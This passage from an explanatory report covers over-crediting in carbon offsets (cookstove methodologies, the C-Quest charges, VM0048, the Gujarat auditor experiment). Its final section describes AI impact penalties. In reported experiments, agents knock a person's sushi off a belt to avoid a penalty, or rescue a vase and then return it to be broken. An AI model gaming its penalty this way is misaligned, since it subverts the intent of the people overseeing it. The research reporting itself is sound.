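The eight ratios in the table multiply to only about 4.6. They don't have to multiply to 9.2, because each is a total for projects with different errors, and because the full formulas subtract the fuel burned after a project starts from the fuel burned before. Suppose a project claims that a household went from 3 tonnes of wood to 2, saving 1 tonne, but the true figures are 2.6 and 2.4. Correcting either figure alone leaves a saving of 0.6 tonnes, a ratio of about 1.7. Correcting both leaves 0.2 tonnes, a ratio of 5.

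### Why metered projects did best

The ratio varied widely between methodologies:

| Methodology and new fuel | Main check on stove use | Over-crediting ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CDM AMS-II.G, firewood | Surveys | 23.5 (0 to 49.3) |
| CDM AMS-II.G, charcoal | Surveys | 21.0 (12.7 to 29.4) |
| Gold Standard simplified, firewood | Surveys | 19.8 (2.5 to 37.2) |
| Gold Standard TPDDTEC, firewood | Surveys and fuel weighing | 8.9 (0 to 26.9) |
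| Gold Standard TPDDTEC, charcoal | Surveys and fuel weighing | 8.6 (4.5 to 12.8) |
| Gold Standard TPDDTEC, bottled gas | Surveys and fuel weighing | 5.9 (0 to 16.3) |
| CDM AMS-I.E, ethanol | Surveys | 5.4 (3.2 to 7.6) |
| Gold Standard metered, wood pellets | Meters or fuel sales | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) |

Under TPDDTEC, staff weigh the fuel that a sample of households burns over several days. This avoids relying on the families' memory, but they may use the new stove more while somebody is watching. Projects only have to repeat the measurement every two years, although stove use can change with the seasons.

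The metered methodology instead tracks fuel in every participating household. It uses the energy the new stove consumed to calculate how much fuel the old one would have needed for the same cooking, so an unused stove earns no credits.

The 1.5 ratio is weak evidence of how well metering works in practice. It comes from three pellet projects that had not yet received any credits, so the researchers used the projects' own forecasts of their reductions. They also accepted these projects' figures for stove use without correction, but replaced or discounted the other projects' figures. Metering is still plausibly better than surveys, because it doesn't depend on what people remember or want to tell an interviewer. But the type of fuel matters too, since ethanol projects did fairly well with surveys.

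Metering also leaves two errors in place. A meter on a stove can't measure how fast a forest regrows. And if a family cooks more because the new stove is cheaper to run, the baseline rises, because it is calculated as if the old stove would have done the extra cooking too. In comments on a proposed UN stove methodology, Gill-Wiehl asked for a deduction to correct for this, possibly with an exception for households that had very little fuel to begin with.

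### The industry's reply

Gold Standard called the research flawed, arguing that it compared project data with research data without showing that the projects' figures were wrong. Credit income pays for training and repairs, so people in these projects might use their stoves more than people in the published studies. This is a reasonable objection to the figures on stove use, because Gill-Wiehl's team did not visit the 51 projects. But it does not apply to the figures on how fast forests regrow or how much wood it takes to make charcoal, because training does not affect either.

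Gold Standard also said that experts disagree about the share of wood that doesn't regrow, which it called the main source of the alleged excess. But correcting that factor alone gave a ratio of 1.7, so it accounts for only part of the 9.2.

Gold Standard also argued that its projects save 2.4 to 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per stove per year, in line with earlier research, whereas a tenfold correction would imply savings of only 0.1 to 0.4 tonnes. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues did find savings that low for firewood stoves, at roughly 0.001 tonnes a day, or about 0.4 tonnes a year. One study that Gold Standard cites found that charcoal users saved 3.5 tonnes per household, which is evidence that some stoves do very well. But another estimates 7.5 tonnes over five years, or 1.5 tonnes a year, well below Gold Standard's range. Some of the other figures it cites describe what a stove could save,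 which doesn't show how many people use the stove.

Verra's *Statement on new cookstoves study* (2024) pointed out that the researchers had examined only Gold Standard and CDM methodologies. Verra no longer allowed new projects to use AMS-II.G by itself and was developing a replacement that included direct measurement. Carbon Pulse's *Cookstove project developers challenge academics’ over-crediting claims* (2023) reports that developers had already challenged the claims in an open letter before the paper was published. Stefanini's *Cookstove project developers poke holes in study alleging rife over-crediting* (2024) reports that a second letter followed.

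Some people who work on stoves rejected the finding, but Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* that many projects receive too many credits. Their title refers to a real difficulty with the original study's preferred remedy of funding only the cleanest stoves. These usually run on fuel or electricity that a household has to keep buying, while the poorest families often gather wood for free.

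Most of the credits behind the 9.2 ratio were issued under older rules. Gold Standard introduced caps on baseline fuel and stove use in October 2021. In 2023 the UN proposed a new way to calculate the share of wood that doesn't regrow. Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Developers urge "peer review" of data for UN's cookstoves metric* (2023) reports that developers broadly welcomed the proposal but questioned some of its data. The research group RMI reports that three stove methodologies, including Gold Standard's metered one, have since earned the ICVCM's quality label.

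### The C-Quest charges

In October 2024, US prosecutors announced fraud and conspiracy charges over stove projects run by CQC Impact Investors, also known as C-Quest Capital, a developer based in Washington, D.C. They charged Kenneth Newcombe, its former chief executive, and Tridip Goswami, its former head of carbon accounting.

The main allegation concerns survey results from two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, says the company received results in August 2021 that showed only about half the reductions it had expected. Newcombe allegedly called this "a disaster for us". Prosecutors say that he, Goswami and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, agreed to change the data and had an outsider fill in false survey forms to match.

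They also allege that employees repaired or rebuilt missing and broken stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working. If staff fix only the sampled stoves, the survey no longer represents the rest. For example, if 60 of 100 sampled stoves work and staff fix another 30, the developer can claim that 90% of all its stoves work, including thousands that nobody has repaired.

Steele pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and agreed to cooperate. OPIS's *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives* reports that a spokesperson for Newcombe denied the charges. Steele admitted his own part in the scheme, but his plea does not establish the guilt of the other two.

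Prosecutors declined to charge the company, citing its voluntary disclosure of the misconduct, its cooperation and its agreement to cancel credits. The company also paid a $1 million fine to settle a civil case with the US commodities regulator over an alleged scheme involving about 6 million credits (Holland & Knight, 2024).

Verra suspended C-Quest's projects and began a review after the company announced in July 2024 that it had reported Newcombe to law enforcement, according to The Edge Singapore. Verra later cancelled five million credits as a result of an internal investigation, according to Keating's *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*. This finding about the credits did not settle whether Newcombe or Goswami had committed a crime.

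A judge delayed the two men's trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was being treated for cancer, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025, the judge declined a government request to speed up the case against him, as Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case* (2025) reports. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Newcombe* lists no verdict, but its entries stop at the indictment. The law presumes both men innocent unless a court convicts them.

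### Matching the check to the error

Suppose 55 of 100 surveyed households use their new stoves, but the developer reports 90. If 90 households told the interviewer they used them, the survey forms accurately record biased answers. An auditor who reads the forms will find nothing wrong, and one who repeats the interviews may well hear the same answers. Stove sensors or fuel sales records would reveal the difference.

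If only 55 households said yes and somebody changed the forms, re-interviewing a random selection of households should expose the false records. The auditor would have to visit homes instead of checking paperwork, and be willing to report a paying client. Repairs to sampled stoves are harder to catch, because a visitor would find each stove working. Sensors installed before the repairs would show that a stove had gone unused for months, and a new sample chosen without the developer's knowledge would include stoves that nobody had repaired.

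None of these checks would catch an inflated default. If the rules allow a developer to assume that 80% of the wood doesn't regrow when the true share is 30%, the project will receive about 2.7 times as many credits as it should, even if every household answers honestly and every meter works. Somebody has to compare the default with independent research and change the rule.

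## Which changes to baselines and audits reduced over-crediting

Registries and regulators have responded to these failures by rewriting the rules for baselines, and some critics also want to change who hires and pays the auditors. Showing that a reform works requires comparing the credits issued under it with an independent estimate of the real savings, and few reforms have been tested this way. The best evidence comes from a trial of baseline methods on forests that had no project and a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. The estimates for the biggest change in the forest market, a new methodology from Verra, are so far only projections.

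### Sharing out one total

Verra released the new methodology, VM0048, in November 2023. It applies to unplanned deforestation, such as gradual clearing by farmers, and does not cover land that someone plans to convert.

Developers using VM0048 no longer pick a reference area or a forecasting model. Data providers working for Verra measure past clearing across a whole country or state and use the annual average as the forecast. They then map the risk of clearing and use the map to divide the forecast among all the forests there. To register a project, the developer must get the project's share of the forecast from Verra.

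Suppose a state has been losing 10,000 hectares of forest a year, and a developer wants to protect 100,000 hectares, most of it remote:

| Risk on the map | Forest in the state (hectares) | Expected clearing a year | Forest in the project (hectares) | Project's share of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (6% a year) | 100,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 300 |
| Medium (1%) | 300,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
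| Low (0.1%) | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 75,000 | 75 |
| Total | 1,400,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 575 |

The project's baseline is 575 hectares a year. Under the old rules, a developer who found a reference area with mostly high-risk forest might have claimed close to 6,000. The new rules require the shares to add up to 10,000, so one forest can get a higher baseline only if another gets a lower one.

ART TREES, a standard from the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions programme, also uses a jurisdiction's average past clearing, but it credits governments for the whole area. Swinfield and colleagues consider both standards a substantial improvement because developers no longer select the reference area and the analysts have no financial stake in the number of credits.

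Under VM0048, project developers still make some choices that affect how many credits they receive. *VM0048 after two years* (2026), by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, points out that developers select the estimate of carbon per hectare and monitor clearing in their own forests. If a developer overstates the carbon per hectare by 25%, the project earns 25% too many credits even if the map is perfect.

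### Fewer credits, on paper

In April 2026, Verra was about to issue the first VM0048 credits. Calyx Global had compared the old and new baselines of 15 established projects in Brazil and projected that they would earn about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more of their credits, some could lose at least 90%, and a few could gain slightly. A second ratings firm, BeZero, also expects substantial cuts. *A first look at VM0048* (Brady, Brady and colleagues) reports that the new maps for four Brazilian states bring many baselines closer to the firm's own estimates for individual projects.

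A 40% cut would not be enough for a typical early project. Applied equally to the projects that Swinfield and colleagues evaluated, it would lower the mean over-crediting ratio from 4.1 to about 2.5. The result would be better if the largest cuts fell on the worst projects, which is the purpose of the maps. Calyx Global reports that the maps closely match its own assessments, but both use many of the same variables, such as distance to roads and rivers, so they could share errors.

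The changeover gave developers another chance to choose their baseline. Verra's 97 existing projects of this type must switch to the new baseline at their first verification after the maps for their jurisdiction have been out for six months. A developer who asked for verification before that deadline could use the old baseline one more time. Developers were seeking verification for five projects in Peru, only three of which were going to use the new maps. In the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia, they were seeking it for four projects, and probably none would use the maps. Some developers may have been unable to wait for the maps, but those with the most to lose from the switch had the strongest reason to seek verification early.

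### When the past is a poor guide

An average of past clearing is a good forecast only if the causes of clearing stay the same. Swinfield and colleagues say both standards use five to six years of history, while Calyx Global says VM0048 uses ten. The length matters when clearing is falling. Suppose a state lost 16,000 hectares a year for five years and then, after a crackdown on illegal clearing, 4,000 a year for the next five. The ten-year average is 10,000, and the average of the most recent five years is 4,000. If clearing stays at 4,000, the ten-year baseline will be 2.5 times the actual clearing.

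A baseline averaged over fewer years is easier to manipulate. Suppose state officials who expect to join a programme allow an extra 5,000 hectares of clearing in the year before it starts. That raises a five-year average by 1,000 hectares and a ten-year average by 500. If the baseline lasts six years, as it does under VM0048, the excess credits cover 6,000 hectares with the five-year average, which is more than the extra area cleared, and 3,000 with the ten-year average. A single developer can rarely shift a whole state's average, so this moral hazard mainly concerns governments.

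Governments can also choose when to join, which is another form of adverse selection. A government that expects clearing to fall, perhaps because it has already planned a new law, has more reason to join than one that expects clearing to rise.

The forecasts can be very inaccurate. Swinfield and colleagues cite research on jurisdictions without a crediting programme, where measured clearing differed from forecasts by as much as 100%. Suppose a state's baseline forecasts 10,000 hectares of clearing, but only 5,000 would have been cleared without the programme. If the government reduces clearing to 4,500 hectares, it earns credits for 5,500 hectares but has saved only 500, which gives an over-crediting ratio of 11.

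Developers can also exploit errors in the risk map when they choose projects, even though VM0048 prevents them from drawing convenient reference areas. Verra publishes the final maps, so anyone can look for forests that appear to be at high risk but aren't. Calyx Global gives the example of a well-protected state reserve at the edge of an area that farmers are clearing. A map based only on land cover and location would assign it the same risk as other forest nearby. If developers enrol many such places, their projects will be over-credited even though the state's total is correct.

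### Measuring the baseline afterwards

Observed-control baselines avoid many of these problems because a new law or a fall in crop prices affects both the project and its controls. Swinfield's team proposes using them to issue forest credits, with methods such as PACT (Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne), the matching method from the team's own evaluation.

PACT typically samples one point for every four hectares of a project, then pairs a random tenth of those points with similar points elsewhere. These control points must be 5 to 2,000 kilometres from the project and at least 5 kilometres from any other REDD+ project. PACT chooses the most similar point by Mahalanobis distance. This measure scales each difference in features such as slope and travel time by how much the feature usually varies, and it avoids counting related features twice.

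To check that the two groups are alike on average, PACT uses the standardised mean difference:

(control average − project average) / typical spread

The spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. Suppose the project's points average 25 hours from the nearest health centre, the controls average 22 hours, and the spread is 10 hours. The result is (22 − 25) / 10 = −0.3. The controls are noticeably easier to reach, and PACT would discard this set because it accepts only values between −0.25 and 0.25.

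The 5-kilometre gap around projects exists because of leakage. Suppose a forest would have lost 700 hectares without a project and loses 600 with it, but 40 of the 100 hectares saved are cleared in the control forest instead. If the control forest is the same size and would also have lost 700 hectares, it now loses 740. The project earns credits for 740 − 600 = 140 hectares, while the net saving is only 60. PACT's developers assume this effect is small when the controls are spread over a wide area. But a 5-kilometre gap won't help if a project changes timber prices across a country.

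### A test on forests without projects

Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested baseline methods on imaginary projects. They picked 27 areas of tropical forest that had no project but resembled real REDD+ sites in size and remoteness, and pretended that a project had started in each in 2011. Since there was no real project to affect clearing, a perfect method would predict exactly the clearing that took place from 2011 to 2021. The forests were real, although Swinfield and colleagues cite this work as a test on simulated landscapes.

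Rau's team compared PACT-style matching with three simple forecasts:

| Method | Fit with actual clearing (1 is perfect) | Average size of error (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed controls | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Forecast from matched land a decade earlier | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Forecast from similar land in the region | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Forecast from the forest's own past | 0.13 | 0.90 |

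The comparison between the first two rows is the most informative because both methods matched land on the same features and differed only in the period in which they measured clearing. The better fit therefore came from measuring the controls at the same time as the project.

All three forecasts were too low on average, by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year. A developer who used one of them at these sites would usually have received too few credits. Forecasting is unreliable, but its errors don't always favour the developer. This makes it more likely that the high baselines of real projects came from developers' choices of methods and sites.

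The observed controls had the opposite error, overestimating clearing by about 0.3 percentage points a year on average. A project that did nothing would therefore have earned credits for about 0.3% of its forest each year. That error is larger than the median saving of 0.18% a year that Swinfield's team found with PACT in 17 real projects. If the same bias affected those estimates, the projects saved less than the team estimated.

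The test covered only 27 sites, so the average bias is uncertain and may not apply elsewhere. Some of the researchers helped develop PACT or have roles in the charity that promotes it, so a test by another group would be useful. The results still support observed controls over simple forecasts, but they do not show that the controls are accurate enough to give each project exactly the credits it has earned.

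Verra already allows this approach for other kinds of forest project. VM0045 compares improved forest management projects with matched plots from national forest surveys, and VM0047 compares tree planting and regrowth projects with matched land. In California, matched plots could have replaced the broad regional averages that favoured owners of wet forest. In Australia, controls would have received the same rain as the projects. These are reasons to expect better baselines, but testing actual VM0045 or VM0047 credits against independent estimates would provide stronger evidence. Rau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no official crediting scheme for avoided deforestation used observed controls.

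### Who bears the risk

Developers dislike observed controls because they can't know in advance how many credits they will earn. Suppose a developer plans on a baseline of 1,000 hectares and expects to hold clearing to 600, and so earn credits for 400. If crop prices fall and the controls lose only 700, the developer can do the same patrols and farm training, still hold clearing to 600, and earn credits for only 100, which is a quarter of the expected income.

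Swinfield and colleagues reply that observed controls would not delay payment, because registries already wait for monitoring results before issuing credits. They add that buyers can reduce the uncertainty by buying from several projects. But a developer with one forest can't spread the risk that way, and it may have to raise money years before its first sale. Rau and colleagues note that REDD+ projects often wait about five years for credit income.

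They suggest keeping forecasts for planning and attracting investors, then adjusting the credits as measurements come in. In the UK, the Woodland Carbon Code lets landowners choose between credits based on a forecast and verified credits that sell for more. An adjustable scheme would need to hold back some credits or money, because a project can leave the registry before its correction is due, as Kariba did. A fixed payment for patrols, with a bonus for measured carbon savings, would also reduce the developer's risk, although somebody else would have to pay for projects that saved little.

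### Baselines set low on purpose

A regulator that can't make the baseline accurate can deliberately set it too low. In Section 1's notation, B is the baseline, K is what would truly have happened and O is what the monitors observed. If the regulator cuts the baseline by a share c, the project earns (1 − c)B − O. This equals the true saving, K − O, when

c = 1 − K/B

Lowering an inflated baseline is easier to get right than discounting the credits when projects have similar forecasting errors but perform differently. If the baseline is 1,000 hectares of clearing and the true figure is 700, the baseline should be cut by 30%, however well the project performed. The right discount on credits is 1 − 1/r, where r is the over-crediting ratio, and it changes with performance. A project that held clearing to 600 hectares has an r of 4 and should get a 75% discount, while one that held it to 200 has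 an r of 1.6 and should get a 37.5% discount.

Neither method distinguishes good projects from bad ones. Suppose two forests each have a baseline of 1,000 hectares of forest loss. The regulator cuts both baselines to 900, and each forest loses 850. The first would have lost 1,000 without its project, so the project saved 150 hectares but earns credits for only 50. The second would have lost 850 anyway, so its project saved nothing but also earns credits for 50. The first developer has to pay for patrols with a third of the income it deserved, while the second has no costs. If the first developer gives up, the cut will have made adverse selection worse.

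A low baseline is less likely to make a project unprofitable when reductions are cheap. Refrigerant plants could still profit from destroying waste gas after regulators lowered the credited ratio of waste gas to refrigerant to 1%. Most forest projects have thinner profit margins.

The UN's new credit market, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, requires baselines below business as usual (Section 1). It is often called Article 6.4, after the part of the agreement that created it. Its supervisors are now applying the requirement to particular types of project. *New Rules, Old Questions* (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, 2026) reports that they approved two new methodologies for cookstoves on 9 October 2026.

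Stoves are a difficult case for this approach because many of the errors are not in the baseline. The household from Section 5 claimed to have reduced its wood use from 3 tonnes to 2, when the true figures were 2.6 and 2.4. A 10% cut lowers the baseline to 2.7 tonnes, so the household earns credits for 0.7 tonnes instead of 1. It saved only 0.2 tonnes, so it is still credited with 3.5 times its actual savings, down from 5 times. Most of the remaining excess comes from understating how much wood it burned afterwards, which a fuel meter would correct.

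The new market's first credits came from a stove project in Myanmar. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that more than 130 groups want the UN to suspend the credits and order an independent investigation, citing concerns about verification, human rights and the environment. Their request doesn't measure over-crediting, and it is too early to say whether the market's low baselines have reduced it.

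A registry could use the tests on forests without projects to set the margin. If a method overestimates clearing in those forests by 0.3 percentage points a year, the registry could subtract that amount from the method's estimates for projects. A deduction based on a measured error is easier to defend than a round number such as 10%, and the registry could reduce it as the method improved.

### Quality labels and ratings

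A quality label could help if it led buyers to pay more for credits with accurate baselines. The ICVCM has approved VM0048 for its label. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* welcomed the decision because it expects the new baselines to make claims significantly stronger. Öko-Institut, however, warned in 2024 that approving three deforestation methodologies put the initiative's integrity at risk.

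The ICVCM approves whole methodologies, so its label does not show whether a particular developer chose a high figure for carbon per hectare. Ratings firms assess individual projects and can check for this. BeZero reports that prices are about 40% higher, on average, for each step up its rating scale. Two steps would nearly double the price (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), roughly making up for the loss of half the credits. But better-rated projects may also have other features that buyers like, so a developer can't count on that increase. BeZero also warns that some projects could become financially unviable if prices don't rise.

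Some buyers set stricter conditions. As of October 2025, the international airline scheme accepted avoided-deforestation credits only from jurisdiction-wide programmes. An individual VM0048 project in a developing country could qualify only if its government included it in such a programme. This gives governments a reason to adopt the newer baselines, although airlines are still exposed to forecasting errors in those programmes.

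### The Gujarat experiment

All of these reforms depend on somebody checking the developer's figures. The best test of how to improve that check comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on 473 industrial plants, many of them textile factories.

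Gujarat already required these plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured air and water pollution. The state also had safeguards much like those in carbon markets. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than the cost of taking and testing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

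The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
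- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat the readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just under it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the engineers' readings. Reports under the new system were 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than those under the old one, which closed at least half of that gap.

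In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more accurately when their clients did not choose and pay them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. The dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face a penalty once the regulator received accurate reports, reduced their pollution the most.

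The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeated readings. Some evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it came from comparing the two years rather than from random assignment.

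### What better auditors could and couldn't fix

Carbon registries could copy much of this design by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a fee on every project, and sending a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In stove projects, that could catch some of the overstated usage figures described in Section 5.

Baselines are harder to check, because no engineer can return ten days later and measure what would have happened without the project. Even an independent auditor will confirm an inflated baseline if the developer followed the rules. Randomly assigning auditors might help when the rules leave room for judgement, as they often do. Cynthia Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. But to reward auditors for accurate baselines, a registry would have to wait years for an observed-control estimate to compare the baselines with.

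The regulator in Gujarat could also punish polluters and had no reason to want false reports, whereas a carbon registry earns more when it issues more credits. Partly for that reason, *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) argues that auditing is a poor guarantee of quality.

To find out whether the problem was limited to a few bad firms, the two researchers looked at 95 Verra projects already known to have claimed too many credits. The projects covered forests, rice farming and cookstoves, and had been through 305 audits. In replies that REDD-Monitor reproduces in *Caveat emptor*, the researchers say that 21 of Verra's 33 auditors had worked on at least one of these projects.

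Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers chose those 95 projects from 2,485 registered ones because they knew the credits were overstated. The sample therefore can't show how common over-crediting is, and Giles and Coglianese say it was never meant to. It does show that the failures involved more than one or two auditors. It is weaker evidence that all auditors are equally lenient, because with 305 audits shared among 33 firms, most of the busy ones would probably appear on the list even if some were much stricter than others. Comparing how often each firm approved good and bad projects would be a better test of that.

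Verra also told Mongabay that the studies behind the criticism do not identify auditing as the fundamental problem. That is largely true of the forest and stove studies, which traced over-crediting mainly to baseline methods, default values and surveys. Giles and Coglianese reply that auditors approved the credits regardless of what caused the over-crediting, so buyers should not treat an audit as proof of quality.

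The auditors' trade association says its members check whether a project follows the rules, while the programme that issues the credits is responsible for the credits' integrity. This is a fair description of the job, but it leaves the programme to decide whether a baseline is believable.

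## AI penalties measured from the starting state or from never acting

Even an exactly calculated baseline can give an AI agent bad incentives. Two natural baselines, the world as it was at the start and the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, can lead agents to do harm that they would rarely do without a penalty.

### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a penalty for very capable AI systems with simple goals. An AI whose goal is to filter spam, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. Like the formula in Section 1, theirs subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward. They wanted the task reward to have a maximum that the AI could easily come close to, so that doing the task slightly better could never justify a large impact.

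Their baseline was the world in which nobody had managed to switch the AI on. To define that world precisely, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate how likely any future is if the signal gets through and if it is blocked. The penalty depends on the difference between these probabilities.

The hard part was deciding which differences should count, because anything the AI does moves atoms, and the changes multiply over time. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that seized power would almost certainly change some of them. The designer would have to exclude facts that depend directly on the AI being on, such as its own electricity use.

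Comparing probabilities also keeps the AI from being penalised for accidents it could not foresee. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and its choice of apricots over biscuits happens to decide the result. If the winner's chance was 50% whether or not the AI was on, the breakfast adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI had instead spread rumours that raised that chance to 70%, the difference of 0.2 would count towards the penalty.

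A penalty can be useless if it tracks the wrong facts. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes an AI whose penalty tracks large objects such as planets. If the AI's work will slightly shift the planets' orbits over a billion years, killing every human adds almost nothing to the penalty by comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of the plant's waste. It would prefer releasing a little poison to releasing a lot of oxygen.

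Armstrong and Levinstein also doubted that anyone could find the right weight safely. A designer could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it gradually, but the useful range might be so narrow that a single step skips it and the AI behaves dangerously. There might be no useful range at all, because news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or later AI research, and those effects would count as impact. They therefore suggested sealing the AI in a box, so that people outside could not tell whether it was on.

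Later researchers replaced "never switched on" with a series of no-ops, which is easier to simulate. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two are slightly different, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. On AXRP, Krakovna credited Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing the comparison with inaction, but called their approach more philosophical than her own. She wanted to see what a measure would do in a specific case.

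### How relative reachability works

The two-vase example in Section 1 treated each state as either reachable or not. The full version of relative reachability also takes account of how long the agent needs to get there. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x, y) = γ^N

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9² = 0.81. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself, and a state that the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. When chance plays a part, reachability is the highest average value of γ^N that any policy can achieve. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted version, which ignores time and measures only the probability of ever arriving.

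The simpler measure in Section 1, which looks only at the way back to the baseline state b, is called unreachability. From the current state s, it equals 1 − reach(s, b). Krakovna and colleagues instead compared s with b as places to set out from:

d(s, b) = the average, over every state x, of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

For each state x, the subtraction gives how much harder x is to reach than in the baseline. If x has become easier to reach, the result is negative, and the "max" replaces it with zero. This step, called truncation, makes the penalty count only losses. Without truncation, the measure takes the absolute value of each difference and counts gains as well.

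Consider a world with three states. A vase sits on a conveyor belt, and in one step the agent can lift it onto the floor. If the agent does nothing, the vase falls off the end of the belt and breaks, and nobody can mend it. The agent can also put a vase from the floor back on the belt, which takes one step. With γ at 0.9, the reachabilities are:

| Setting out from | To "on the belt" | To "on the floor" | To "broken" |
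|---|---|---|---|
| On the belt | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| On the floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vase starts on the belt, so the first row describes the starting-state baseline. Suppose the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Subtracting the third row from the first gives differences of 1, 0.9 and −0.1. Truncation sets negative differences to zero, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.633. If the agent lifts the vase to the floor instead, the differences are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.09, and the penalty is (0.1 + 0 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.063. Under this baseline, saving the vase brings a tenth of the penalty for doing nothing.

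The inaction baseline uses the third row for comparison, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. An agent that does nothing therefore has a penalty of zero. If it saves the vase, the first two differences are negative and the third is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the penalty is 0.19 / 3 = 0.063. The agent receives this small penalty because reaching the state with a broken vase would now take two steps, whereas inaction would already have led there.

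### Taking a person's food

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in a 2019 revision of their paper. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts at each task, in grids of a few squares. The team used a perfect model of the grid to calculate the results of doing nothing. They scored behaviour from 0 (the behaviour they were trying to prevent) to 1 (the behaviour they wanted), and the agent never saw this score. For each penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best, so a result of 0 means that none of the eight worked.

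In the Sushi test, the agent has to cross a restaurant to a goal worth 50 points. A dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can walk straight to the goal or go through the dish's square, knocking the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

Adding a relative reachability penalty with a starting-state baseline made the agent behave worse. It knocked the sushi off the belt and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to prefer either route and usually left the sushi alone.

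The three-state world shows why. If we replace the vase with sushi and breaking with being eaten, the numbers stay the same. The agent's penalty is 0.633 if the person eats the sushi and 0.063 if the agent takes it away. This creates an incentive for interference, where the agent prevents a change it did not cause, because the change would count as impact. Since taking the sushi doesn't delay the agent, even a very small weight on the penalty is enough to make the agent take it.

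Attainable utility, the related measure that tracks other goals instead of states, also produced interference. Unreachability did not, but only because the agent could never restore the grid's exact starting arrangement, even by saving the sushi. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choices. Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artefact of the test.

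The inaction baseline removed the problem for every measure. The person also eats the sushi in the baseline world, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

In the 20-step Vase test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and every penalty with a starting-state baseline also did well. The incentive that made the agent take the sushi was useful here because people wanted the agent to keep the vase from breaking.

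When the penalty used an inaction baseline with either discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and then put the vase back to be broken. It scored 0. This is the undoing incentive, which AI papers call "offsetting", though it has nothing to do with carbon credits.

In the three-state world, if the weight is 10 and the agent lifts the vase on the first of 20 steps, it earns 50 points whatever it does next. If it keeps the vase safe, the penalty is 0.063 × 10 on every step, or about 13 points in total. If it puts the vase back at once, the total is about 1 point, because the penalty stops when the vase breaks. Changing the weight scales both totals by the same factor, so putting the vase back always leads to a smaller penalty. A high enough weight would stop the agent from rescuing the vase in the first place.

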